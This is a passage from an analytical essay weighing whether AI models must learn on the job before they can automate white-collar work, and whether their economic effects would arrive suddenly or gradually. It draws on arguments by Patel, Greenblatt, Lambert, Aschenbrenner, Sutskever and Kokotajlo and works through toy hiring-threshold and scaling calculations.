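He also imagines a company with a large computing budget training a model for one job. It would give the model suitable tools and a classifier, a program that recognises cases unlike those in training, so that the model could pass them to a supervisor, much as junior staff do at many firms. Such a model could do a narrow job without learning anything after release, as long as the job stayed the same. At the support desk, though, it might send the missing payroll report to the manager every time, while Ana would need less help each month.

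Mowshowitz's argument is weakened by the fact that he hadn't built what he described. He felt that the solution was "One Weird Trick" away, or perhaps ten tricks combined, and that he could find them if he had a team and concentrated on it. Patel could fairly reply that he never needed a team of engineers to train an editor, but a team that solved the problem once could sell the result to thousands of podcasters. Patel's hundred hours were also far less than a company could spend, though Mowshowitz agreed that it wouldn't yet make sense for Patel to spend more.

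Mowshowitz firmly holds the weak claim. He wrote that models could transform the economy even if they stayed at roughly their 2025 level and never learned continually. He also suspects that Patel's work is harder to automate than most, since Patel is exceptionally good at it and most white-collar work is less bespoke. He is more cautious about whether models can match human learning, which he thought possible with a technique as important as the one behind reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. He is therefore optimistic about future methods but does not make the strong claim about the models that existed when he wrote.

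Greenblatt's two objections are in some tension. He says that ordinary methods, fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, would fix the podcast tasks, so he accepts that models may do those tasks badly because they fail to learn. But he also says that agents mostly fail for other reasons, such as confusion, which implies that this training wouldn't help with most useful work. The second objection may also explain why nobody was selling such training. Greenblatt guessed that companies had easier improvements to make elsewhere, because something other than learning was usually the main obstacle.

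Amodei's account of Claude Code users, given eight months later, fits this. But both men were talking about programming, and the main obstacle can change. If developers fix the confusion, a larger share of the remaining failures will be ones that only experience could prevent. Greenblatt's observation was a good reason for companies to work on other things in 2025, but it is little reason to expect that learning will stay unimportant.

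Like Patel, Greenblatt doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress, so he did not make the strong claim about the models of that time. But he expected much of that progress to come from ways to compensate for inefficient learning. Models could build their own practice environments, use enormous amounts of computing power where feedback is scarce, and learn a skill once and share it across many copies. He thought AI would probably automate AI research completely before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. That would come close to the strong claim for one occupation, although some of these methods are themselves ways of learning from experience.

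### Whether AI has to learn as people do

In August 2025, Nathan Lambert objected in his AI newsletter, *Interconnects*, to measuring models against human learning. He wrote that the industry is no longer trying to build a bird and is instead turning the Wright brothers' invention into a Boeing 737 as fast as it can. He sees the same mistake in the claim that models can't reason. He says that they do reason, though not as people do, and that AI systems will likewise learn continually without learning as people do.

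Engineers can sometimes match a natural ability by other means, as they did with flight. That doesn't mean they will succeed with learning on the job, and airliners still can't do some things birds can, such as land on a branch.

Lambert's more substantial argument is that nobody has tested a model fairly. He knew of no one who had digitised all the relevant context of their job and made it easy for a model to read. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything he had written for Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens, which would have fitted into the largest context windows of the time. He was sure that an agent given all his posts, tagged by subject and popularity with readers, could give him useful advice on how to format his work.

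Lambert therefore called continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Companies need to store a worker's records, retrieve the right ones, and let several models work through them at length. He expected better management of this context in 2026, but thought in-context learning would not feel like rapid adaptation until about 2027.

He also admitted that he had never tried giving a model his 500,000 tokens. Finished posts leave out the drafts he rejected and his reasons for rejecting them, which are what an editor would most want to know. And he agreed with Patel that, without the new memory features, language models were "hopeless" at continual learning. Much of the field has since adopted his framing. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) observed that researchers largely treat continual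 learning as a matter of managing context. They could all be wrong to look for a solution there.

Lambert quotes the AI researcher François Chollet asking Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. Within a single session there may be no difference, but one appears the next morning, as it did at Ana's support desk. Lambert's proposed system would keep the lessons from each session in its records. So if on-the-job learning means lasting improvement, he is arguing that models can have it without weight updating, not that they can do without it. The same goes for Mowshowitz's collection of saved examples.

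Amodei goes further and suggests that a model may not need to improve over months at all if it can read enough on its first day to match an experienced employee.

Lambert accepts the weak claim but is less interested in the strong one. He doubts that developers should want to replace people, and looks forward to having a future version of ChatGPT as a co-editor. He also concedes that his approach might not lead to superintelligence. Novel biological research, for example, would require a model to master behaviour it must learn from scratch.

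### Where Patel and Amodei part

Patel rejects the strong claim. He told Amodei that even if computer use were solved, models' inability to learn would stop him from handing them "an actual job". He is nearly as doubtful about the weak claim. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2025, he wrote that without progress in continual learning, white-collar work would change little, even if companies collected more data on that work.

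That is harder to defend, because the weak claim requires so little. His own forecast of job losses is consistent with AI taking over trillions of dollars' worth of work a year, and AI companies could also earn a great deal from help that doesn't fully replace any employee.

Amodei describes several stages between a model that helps with programming and one that does a software engineer's whole job. A model may write 90% of the lines of code, and later all of them. It may then do 90% of what software engineers do today, including testing and writing memos, and later all of it. Even then, he says, engineers may find new work managing the models, and a 90% fall in demand for engineers would come later still. Patel's objection about whole jobs applies mainly to the later stages, but AI companies can earn money at every stage.

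The strong claim will be difficult to test, because Amodei expects models to gain the missing ability soon anyway. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years Patel would be as happy with an AI editor as with a person who had worked for him for six months. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. If a good AI editor appears in 2028 and it learned the job by doing it, Amodei's forecast will have been correct, but so will Patel's view that models needed to learn on the job.

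## Why the effects might arrive suddenly

Even if developers teach models to learn on the job, the value of AI might just grow somewhat faster each year instead of jumping. People who expect a jump have several separate reasons, some stronger than others.

### The worker who drops in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something like a jump in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a year before Patel did. He wrote that GPT-4 was clever enough to do a fair part of many people's jobs, but was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and hadn't read the company's documents, talked to colleagues or studied the code. A human hire is quite useful after a month, and he called the task of getting a model to that point the "onboarding problem".

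He thought very long context windows might solve it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had used a dictionary and a grammar in its context window to learn a language that wasn't on the internet. His solution relies mostly on reading, so his view is closer to Amodei's than to Patel's.

Aschenbrenner also wanted models to be able to work on a problem for the equivalent of months instead of minutes, and to use a computer as a person does. With all three improvements, he expected a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages its colleagues and works on its own for weeks to finish a project.

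He expected a jump because the weaker systems that come first take more work to adopt. A company has to change its procedures and build software around them before they are worth much, while it could give a drop-in worker a job straight away. If the technology improves faster than companies can make these changes, they will still be getting little out of the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrives. He wrote that the rise in value "could be somewhat discontinuous" and compared it to a sonic boom.

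Suppose a company needs two years to rebuild its invoicing around a weak agent. If the drop-in worker arrives after one year, the company goes from almost no benefit to the full benefit. If the worker arrives after six years, the company will have used the weak agent for four of them, and the jump will be smaller. So Aschenbrenner's argument depends on fast progress, and he expected agents that resembled co-workers by 2027. A company that believed him would also have a reason to postpone the rebuilding, which would make the eventual jump larger.

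The coding revenue that Su described came from models that were far from drop-in workers. So in programming, at least, some of the value that Aschenbrenner thought might arrive late has already arrived.

### What Patel adds

Patel's "huge discontinuity" in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay depends only on continual learning, whereas Aschenbrenner's jump depends on three improvements together. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argued that companies would quickly adopt models that learn continually. Slow adoption is usually explained by the time new technology takes to spread, but he dismissed this explanation as "cope" for abilities the models lack. If models were really like people on a server, he thought, companies would find them easier to take on than people. A model could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't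 easily tell who is good, but a company that has tested one copy of a model knows what the next copy will be like.

He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, and that AGI could do whatever they do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every new kind of labour must take decades to spread. But immigrants join any one company a few at a time, in positions it already knows how to manage. It is less clear that a company could absorb ten thousand new workers in a month, however capable they were.

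Patel also wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. The gap has since narrowed. Su reported $40 billion a year for Anthropic alone, which is about a five-hundredth of $20 trillion, or less than three orders of magnitude below it. There is still room for an enormous jump, but frozen models have closed more of the gap than one would expect from Patel's argument.

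He also did not expect the discontinuity to happen overnight. Competition pushes companies to release advances early, so he predicted that the first version of continual learning would be broken and that there would be plenty of warning before a model learned as people do. If learning improves in stages, the value of AI can jump only when something turns a small improvement in learning into a large rise in value.

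### The point at which a company hires the model

Hiring decisions can make the effects of AI arrive suddenly, because a company that needs one worker usually picks one candidate. Suppose a company scores performance in a job from 0 to 100. A new employee starts at 40 and closes about 63% of the remaining gap to 100 every 3 months, so she reaches about 78 after 3 months and 92 after 6. An AI model that doesn't learn on the job stays at 70.

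The model is better for roughly the first two months, but the company cares about the whole period that it expects to employ somebody, say 24 months. If a worker starts at S and approaches 100 with a time constant of τ months, the average score over T months is

100 − (100 − S) × (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

For the employee, S is 40, τ is 3 and T is 24, which gives an average of about 92.5. The frozen model averages 70, so at equal pay the company hires the person.

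If the model can learn, it starts at 70 and approaches 100. With a time constant of 24 months, it averages 81, and the company still prefers the person. Halving the time constant to 12 months raises the average to 87, but the company's choice stays the same. Halving it again to 6 months raises the average to 92.6, just above the person's, and the model gets the job. The second halving raised the average by slightly less than the first, but it moved all the work from the person to the model.

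The model also doesn't have to learn as fast as she does. It can take twice as long to improve by the same amount because it starts at 70 and she starts at 40. Patel asks for AI that learns as quickly as a human, but an employer would need less from a model that is already good on its first day.

With staff turnover, the model can learn even more slowly and still match human employees. If the employee leaves after 24 months, her replacement starts at 40, while the model continues from where it was. Over 48 months the two employees still average 92.5, but the model has twice as long to make up for its slow start, so a time constant of about 12 months is enough to match them. This would matter at Ana's support desk, where turnover is high.

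The model will probably be cheaper as well. Suppose the person costs $60,000 a year and the model $10,000. The company should then accept somewhat worse work to save $50,000, and how much worse depends on the cost of mistakes. If one point of average performance is worth $4,000 a year, the saving makes up for 12.5 points, and the model needs to average only 80.

| Value of one point per year | Points that the $50,000 saving is worth | Average the model needs | Longest time constant that is short enough |
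|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25 | 67.5 | No learning needed |
| $4,000 | 12.5 | 80 | About 27 months |
| $10,000 | 5 | 87.5 | About 11 months |
| Equal pay, no saving | 0 | 92.5 | About 6 months |

Taking price into account therefore weakens the claim that models must learn before they can take jobs. Where mistakes cost little, the company would already do better with the frozen model. In jobs where mistakes are expensive, which are often the better-paid ones, the choice depends on whether the model can learn.

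A company that switches from human workers to AI exactly at the threshold gains nothing at first, because the two are then equally good value. Its gain grows as the model keeps improving. But the amount of work that AI does jumps immediately, and so does the AI vendor's revenue. Vendors' revenue could therefore jump in a year when the economy as a whole was hardly any better off.

### From one job to many

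The economy has many thresholds, so the total value of AI could still rise smoothly. Suppose there are 100 kinds of job of equal value, and the time constant of the best model starts at 48 months and halves every year, to 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the thresholds are spread evenly, so that each halving is enough for another 20 kinds of job, AI takes over 20 kinds every year for five years. The total then rises steadily even though each company sees an abrupt change.

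The total jumps if the thresholds lie close together. Suppose 80 of the 100 kinds need a time constant between 12 and 6 months, and each of the other halvings adds five. The running total then goes 5, 10, 90, 95, 100. It doubles in the second year and grows ninefold in the third, which would have taken slightly more than three years at the earlier rate.

The value of AI also jumps if AI suddenly learns much faster. With the thresholds spread evenly again, suppose a breakthrough cuts the time constant from 24 months to 1.5 in the second year. AI then goes from 20 kinds of job to all 100 in that year, which would otherwise have taken four years.

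The invented jobs above suggest that real thresholds are spread out. They differ only in the cost of a mistake, yet the time constant they require ranges from 6 to 27 months, and some need no learning at all. Real jobs also differ in wages, in how long they take to learn and in how good a frozen model already is at them.

Patel observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people vary enormously in how much they contribute to knowledge work, while copies of a model are all about equally good. He thinks a disproportionate share of the value comes from the best people. Comparing models with the average worker therefore makes models look more valuable than they are, but once a model matches the best, its effect "might be quite explosive". This is a good reason to expect abrupt change within an occupation, because an employer could then have a thousand top performers as easily as one.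 But it doesn't imply that different occupations would reach that point in the same year.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. That fivefold rise is slower than doubling every year, so although most people would find it alarmingly fast, it wouldn't count as a jump if AI's value had already been doubling annually. Davidson was also forecasting what AI could do, and companies might take longer to use it.

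AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate it represents. It reports that large ones are extremely rare in technology generally and finds no convincing argument that one is more likely in AI, though it leaves the question open. But the paper is about progress in AI, and closely bunched thresholds could make revenue jump even while AI improved smoothly.

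### Skill that nobody can use yet

A jump could also come from abilities that models already have. Aschenbrenner calls releasing them "unhobbling". He gives the example of someone who has to answer hard maths problems with the first thing that comes to mind. With scratch paper, that person would get many more right without having any more mathematical talent. Models likewise got more answers right when developers had them write out their reasoning step by step.

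The clearest evidence he gives comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On METR's set of tasks for agents, GPT-4 solved 5% when it had only been trained to predict text. The version OpenAI released, after further training, solved 20%. By mid-2024, better training of this kind, along with tools and supporting software, had raised the figure to nearly 40%. Performance therefore rose about eightfold with the same underlying model.

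If a lack of learning now holds back a lot of ability, removing that obstacle could have a similar effect. Suppose a model's value is its skill multiplied by the share of that skill that companies can use. If skill doubles every year while the usable share stays at 10%, value also doubles every year. If learning on the job then raises the share to 80% within one year, value rises sixteenfold that year, eightfold from the larger share and twofold from the usual growth in skill. If the share instead rises over three years, to 20%, 40% and then 80%, value quadruples each year, which is two years' growth at the earlier rate. The size of the jump therefore depends as much on how quickly the obstacle goes away as on how much skill it was holding back.

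The longer models go without learning on the job, the more unused skill builds up. But companies also have longer to fit the weaker models into their work, which leaves less of that skill unused. Aschenbrenner's sonic boom would happen only if companies do this slowly.

Learning might now be a larger part of what is missing than it was when he wrote. Models have made obvious progress on two of his three improvements. They reason at length before answering, and they operate computers much better, if Amodei's recollection of the test scores is right. If these were the other main obstacles, solving onboarding would remove the last one and release the value that all three had held back. But the METR results are a reason not to expect too much from one change. The raw model became more useful through several improvements over more than a year, and after each one, some other weakness still limited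 it.

### Many copies, one set of lessons

Patel imagines copies of one model working across the whole economy and sharing what they learn, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the world. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Forecasters usually use "intelligence explosion" to mean a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems. In Patel's version, the model becomes superhuman through the breadth of its experience, even if nobody improves the learning method any further.

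In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) had already described what this would mean inside a company. Google's chief executive gets filtered reports about a business that no one person could follow. A central AI could instead send out specialised copies of itself to do the work, then collect what they learned from each customer conversation and engineering decision, perhaps as summaries or as changes to its weights. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. He gave only a 25% chance that automated companies will work roughly this way.

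Beren Millidge suggested to him a similar arrangement for the whole economy. Agents would do jobs, then return their lessons to a "hive mind" model. From time to time, its developers would train it on what all the agents had learned.

Copies of a model can make up for slow learning by pooling their experience. Ana handles about 290 chats a month. Suppose a model needs a hundred times as many chats as she does to learn the same lesson. Working at her pace, a single copy would need more than eight years to learn what she learns in a month. A thousand copies would handle 290,000 chats a month, and if they could combine their experience perfectly, they would learn it in about three days.

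Each job the model wins could also make the next one easier to win, because more copies would share their lessons. At the company that scores its workers from 0 to 100, if a single copy learned the job with a time constant of 60 months, it would be far too slow to win the job at equal pay. This example assumes that the time constant is divided by the number of copies that share lessons. Companies can hire the first copies for jobs where a point is worth $2,000, because those jobs need no learning. Three copies bring the time constant down to 20 months, which is short enough for the job where a point is worth $4,000. Six bring it to 10 months, enough for the $10,000 job, and ten bring it to 6 months, enough to beat the employee even at equal pay.

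This loop seems to me the best reason to expect the model to cross the thresholds for many jobs in quick succession, since it would learn faster as it spread.

The case for a sudden jump also depends on generous assumptions. The jobs have to be alike enough for lessons to carry over, and the first copies of a model may learn little about high-stakes jobs from the low-paid ones open to them. Later copies will meet fewer surprises than earlier ones did, and companies may refuse to share what a model learned from their confidential work. Lessons about one company's habits, such as whose calendar takes priority, would not help much at the next company.

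### A fifteen-year-old sent out to work

Ilya Sutskever described a similar learner in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He thinks the term AGI has misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job. He said a human being isn't an AGI by that standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to acquire it. He imagines building a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Releasing it would involve a period of trial and error.

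This allows for a jump, but the first months would be less dramatic than with Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. A company that hired the fifteen-year-old would at first get a trainee. If all the trainees started in the same year and took about the same time to learn, their value could still rise steeply soon afterwards.

Patel introduced the idea of merging the copies when he asked Sutskever whether he expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever answered that rapid economic growth was likely. He expected a strong push to put fast learners to work unless regulation prevented it, and faster growth in countries with friendlier rules. But he also said the world is very big, different parts of it move at different speeds, and the pace was hard to predict. He did not say that merging would make the learner far more powerful, so his answer supports Patel more on growth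 than on an intelligence explosion.

Sutskever also doubted that one company's model would learn everything. He expected competitors to specialise. One company's AI might become very good at litigation, for example, after a large investment of computing power and experience that others wouldn't want to repeat. Patel objected that a company with a humanlike learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently.

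Patel's reasoning is stronger, though Sutskever can point out that rivals have caught up with past advances in AI. If Sutskever is right about specialisation, experience would build up in several smaller pools, and each would gain less than Patel's single model. Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Aschenbrenner's argument about unprepared companies would fit a shorter forecast better.

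### Computers that are already running

New technologies often spread slowly because somebody has to build the factories first. Greenblatt's reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay contains a calculation that suggests this might not hold back a model that learns well. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, in a lifetime. He expected AI companies to be using 10²⁷ for a single training run before long. Dividing one by the other gives

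10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If a model learned as much from each experience as the best human learners do, and needed no more computing power than a brain, one training run could contain about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that existing computers would then almost immediately produce "vastly superhuman AIs". He presumes that even 10²⁶ operations, or about 330 lifetimes, would be enough for very superhuman ones.

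The same figures give a rough idea of how many workers this would supply. At 30 years of learning per lifetime, 3,300 lifetimes come to about 100,000 years. If the training run lasted 100 days, its computers could instead run about 365,000 learners at the brain's rate. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would put in the hours of roughly 1.5 million people with 40-hour jobs. That would be a huge workforce for one company to acquire by changing its software, but it is a small fraction of the world's knowledge workers. Replacing most of them would take many more computers, unless each learner did far more than a person in the same time.

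Greenblatt's conclusion requires learning that is efficient and uses little computing power, and he doubts that both conditions will hold. He agrees with Patel that a model able to learn continuously might become superintelligent quite rapidly, but adds that this could take longer if such learning needs a lot of computing power. If a model needed a thousand times as much computing power as a brain for each experience, the 3,300 lifetimes would shrink to about three, and the 365,000 learners to 365. If AI companies make up for inefficient learning with more computing power, as he expects, the first useful learners would probably each need a lot of it, so existing computers would run fewer of them.

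More computing power doesn't give a model this experience either. A model can study thousands of textbooks or practise in simulations as fast as its computers allow, but it can learn some things, such as whether an apology keeps one of Ana's customers, only by waiting to see what happens.

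## Why the effects might build up gradually

Six months after he forecast a discontinuity, Patel gave several reasons to expect slower change. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that continual learning will improve in stages, that rivals will copy each stage, and that a model will gain less and less from each extra copy at work. The first two reasons concern how the ability to learn arrives, while the third concerns what it is worth once it exists. The money an ability earns can rise steeply even when the ability itself improves in small steps.

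### Learning that arrives in versions

Patel compares continual learning to in-context learning. GPT-3 was so good at in-context learning that OpenAI called its 2020 paper on the model *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, but it didn't "solve" the problem. Models have since become much better at understanding what is in their context window, and the window has grown from about 2,000 tokens to the million that Muse Ember accepts, which is about nine doublings in six years. Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be progress, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

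Trajectory's automatic retraining looks like a modest early version of learning on the job. According to Inc. Russia, the legal and financial AI firms Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory has 18 employees, far fewer than the giants Patel had in mind. It is about a year old and already has at least three serious competitors, which fits his view that rivals will never be far behind.

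His earlier Dwarkesh Podcast essay, from June 2025, had already predicted a broken first version and given even odds of humanlike learning by 2032. Five to ten years from December 2025 runs from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, so his date hardly moved, but his view of the years in between changed. In June he wrote as if developers would solve continual learning at a single moment, while in December he said there would be no such moment. He also argued against the idea of a runaway leader, a company whose model learns from its customers, wins more customers with what it has learned, and leaves everyone else behind. He still expected billions of humanlike intelligences to merge what they learn within a decade or two, but at the end of a long series of improvements.

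Patel accepts that a company that suddenly produced a complete solution would win outright. But he expects one company to make a start, and its rivals to try the feature, work out how it was done and improve on it slightly. Earlier supposed advantages, such as data from chatbot users, have not stopped the three leading companies from overtaking one another every month or so.

He later gave a reason to doubt this. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He thinks the gap is small because developers can train a model on a leading model's output, which anyone can buy, though they can't copy its training tricks this way. But a method of continual learning would be a training trick, so rivals could collect the answers of a model that had learned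 a lot from its customers without finding out how it keeps learning. They couldn't see a customer's private version at all.

Copying mainly limits how far one company can pull ahead of the others. It doesn't make the effect on the economy gradual, because customers get an ability sooner and more cheaply when three companies offer it within four months of one another than when one company has it alone.

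By the end of June 2026, Patel was imagining faster progress. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, he sketches how things might look at the end of 2027. A model works with someone for a week, and if it gets a thumbs up, the developer's software puts what it learned into its weights. The model gets better at tasks close to those it can already do, then at tasks close to those, until most of its improvement comes from experience after release.

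Patel offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim that it would be human-level learning. Even if each weekly round made the model only 2% more valuable, it would be 2.8 times as valuable after a year. If its value had previously been growing by 30% a year, that would be more than three years' growth in one.

### The size of a difference in degree

Greenblatt's reply to Patel also suggests that progress will be gradual. If models differ from people only in how much they learn from each example and how reliably they judge their own work, developers can narrow both gaps bit by bit. There would then be no obvious moment when models go from not learning to learning.

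Even so, the practical effect could change quite quickly. Suppose the manager at Ana's support desk corrects the model five times a week. If the model needs 1,000 corrections to learn a lesson, that takes nearly four years, and the software will have changed by then. If it needs 100, that takes 20 weeks, and if it needs 10, two weeks. Both improvements are tenfold, but the manager might not find the model worth correcting until after the second.

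The gap with people may also be very wide. In his essay on the data black hole, Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. He calculates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure and 200 trillion is a million times, so his estimate is towards the upper end. He also gives a wider range, from thousands to millions of times. If sample efficiency doubled every year, closing a thousandfold gap would take about ten years and a millionfold gap about twenty.

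Larger models learn more from each example, so perhaps companies could close the gap by building bigger ones. Patel answers this with a formula from a well-known paper on training, called Chinchilla. The formula adds up the error that comes from having too few weights and the error that comes from having too little data. In a well-balanced model these are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would have no error of the first sort, so its error from lack of data could double without making the total worse. That error falls only slowly as the data, D, increases, at about D^(−0.3), so the model could manage with less data by a factor of

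2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10

A tenfold saving doesn't go far against a gap of thousands or more. Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The calculation implies that making models larger can't be the whole answer, but developers can also improve how they train models, and Greenblatt thinks they are doing so. Patel says it isn't clear that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, because companies have mostly added more and better data. The companies publish too little to settle the question. The formula is also based on how well a model predicts text, which may be a poor measure of how fast it learns a job.

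Others dispute how much more efficiently people learn than AI does. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to comparing a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with the vast amount of data used to train a self-driving car, because the teenager has already spent years learning about the world and the practice only fine-tunes what they know. Patel, who uses a figure of 20 hours, replies that self-driving car companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life as training.

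He also rejects the idea that evolution did most of the training beforehand. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a trained brain, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He suspects that evolution instead produced a very good way of learning. If he is right, developers may be missing a method, and sample efficiency could improve slowly for years and then jump when somebody finds it. Greenblatt's argument supports gradual progress only if no such method exists or if developers also find it bit by bit.

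### From monthly updates to daily ones

Kokotajlo also expects stages, but with a sharp change at the end. In his June 2025 reply to Patel, he described the sequence in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, developers fine-tune the model on new data every week and eventually every day, and a growing share of the data comes from real work. He called this early approach "janky". Partway through 2027, automated research replaces it with something more elegant and more like human learning. In a reply to the December essay, he added a stage of monthly updates before the weekly ones. He still expected roughly this sequence, but thought it would take longer than in the scenario.

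At the support desk, a model updated monthly could keep misdiagnosing the time-tracking complaint for a month after the manager's correction. If it were updated daily, it might get the complaint right the next morning, as Ana does. But Ana handles only about 13 chats a working day, and a model that needs hundreds of examples can't learn much from 13, however often its developer updates it.

The developer could combine chats from many companies, so frequent updates would quickly spread lessons the companies share. Those updates would help much less with a lesson that matters at only one company. Patel makes a similar point in his June 2026 essay on learning on the job, where he calls continual learning and sample efficiency "deeply connected problems" because a single job supplies so little data. Kokotajlo's early stages would therefore give an employer only part of what a new employee provides,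 and his forecast of humanlike learning depends on the better method that comes later.

### Whether a poor learner could discover how to learn

Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would invent that ability. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of forecasts that AGI is near, agrees and considers the idea almost supernatural. Bouchard argues that an AI unable to do research can't do the research needed to gain that ability.

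Kokotajlo replied that AI only has to speed up ordinary research. He imagined a future model that writes practically all the code, analyses results well and suggests follow-up experiments. If continual learning were still 5 to 15 years away at the ordinary pace, such a model might cut that to 1 to 3 years.

This fivefold speed-up accounts for the whole difference between Patel's date of 2032 and Kokotajlo's of the end of 2028, so the two could agree about how hard the problem is. Kokotajlo also expected superhuman programmers by about early 2028. If Patel is right that the problem would otherwise take until the end of 2032, five years of work would remain at the start of 2028. At five times the speed, that work would take one year and finish at the end of 2028.

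But a fivefold speed-up would be hard to achieve. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and analysis and the other half waiting for experiments to run. Even if AI did the code and analysis instantly, research would go only twice as fast, and the five years would shrink to two and a half. For a fivefold speed-up, AI would have to eliminate 80% of the research time. Waiting may be a particular problem here, because fully testing whether a model improves over six months in a job takes six months. Researchers could use simulated jobs instead, but they would need to know that the simulations were good enough.

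Nobody knows how much work remains. Bouchard complains that the dates in *AI 2027* are guesses, and that any of the discoveries could take a tenth as long as guessed or ten times as long. If the remaining work would take fifty years instead of five, a fivefold speed-up would still leave ten years.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, gives Kokotajlo some support. Forethought expects the first AI that matches people at AI research to generalise less well and learn less from each example, but to make up for it with faster thinking and more copies. It also argues that running out of human-made data would slow every later stage by about the same proportion. If successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, for example, they might take 18, 9 and 4.5, so progress would still accelerate. But this argument starts with an AI that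 already matches human researchers, and Patel and Bouchard doubted that a poor learner would ever get that far.

Events since then have moved opinion somewhat towards Kokotajlo's view. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research will soon be automated end to end. His company is trying to do this, so he knows the work well but has a stake in the answer.

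Patel now treats the question as open. In his essay on the data black hole, he did not settle whether AIs that learn inefficiently could solve the remaining research problems, leaving that for a later post. In August 2026, he told Greenblatt that he had historically been quite sceptical of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They discussed whether AI research is easy enough to check for this to happen.

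*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on the interview, sums up Patel's general view as being that AI learns a task only if it has plenty of well-specified examples with checkable results. AI research only partly meets that standard. A program can check in hours whether new code makes training faster, but checking whether a new method would turn a model into a good colleague is much harder. Automated research might therefore speed up everything except making models into good colleagues, which is the part Patel cares about most.

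If Kokotajlo is right, the clumsy stages would be followed by several years' worth of progress on learning in about one year. Employers would learn little from the gradual part of his sequence about what was coming.

### What the millionth copy learns

Steady improvements can still make value grow quickly. Su reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 400-fold in under two years, which is at least 20-fold a year, and that growth came from models that learned nothing between releases. Three years of such growth in a single year would multiply Anthropic's $40 billion in revenue by 8,000, to more than the world produces in a year. The trend would have to slow down before such a jump was even possible.

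Patel imagines an AI company that hires out copies of a model as consultants and pools what they learn. He suggests that each of the first thousand copies would learn a great deal, and each of the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would come across something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law, with every tenfold increase in copies cutting errors by the same proportion.

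He gives no data or exponent, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a single copy spoils 16% of its projects, and that this share falls as N^(−0.2), where N is the number of copies that share lessons. Going from a thousand copies to a million multiplies the share by 1,000^(−0.2), or about a quarter, which takes it from about 4% to about 1%.

| Copies that share lessons | Projects spoiled | Extra projects saved per 1,000, compared with the row above |
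|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | – |
| 1,000 | 4% | 120 |
| 1 million | 1% | 30 |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | 7.5 |

This would greatly weaken the loop in which each job a model gets helps it to get the next. In the earlier example, 3, 6 and 10 copies cut the time constant from 60 months to 20, 10 and 6 months. If the time constant fell as N^(−0.2) instead of N^(−1), the same reductions would take 243, 7,776 and 100,000 copies. One company couldn't provide enough low-stakes jobs for that many copies, though a whole country might. The loop would still work, but it would need far more customers at the start.

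If the exponent were 0.5 instead, 9, 36 and 100 copies would be enough. The exponent probably differs a lot between jobs. A support desk gets the same complaints over and over, so a few thousand copies might meet nearly everything. In medicine or scientific research, rare cases can matter enormously, and the millionth copy might well see one.

Value also doesn't always rise smoothly as errors fall. Suppose a client pays a human to check the model's work until it spoils no more than 1% of projects. The first thousand copies remove most of the errors, but the client stops paying the checker only when there are a million. Under a power law, value grows gradually if each error costs about the same or if clients' standards vary widely.

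### What would still be missing

In his December essay, Patel predicted that AI companies would make significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But he expected that models still wouldn't be able to do all knowledge work, and that earning trillions would also require "X, Y, and Z".

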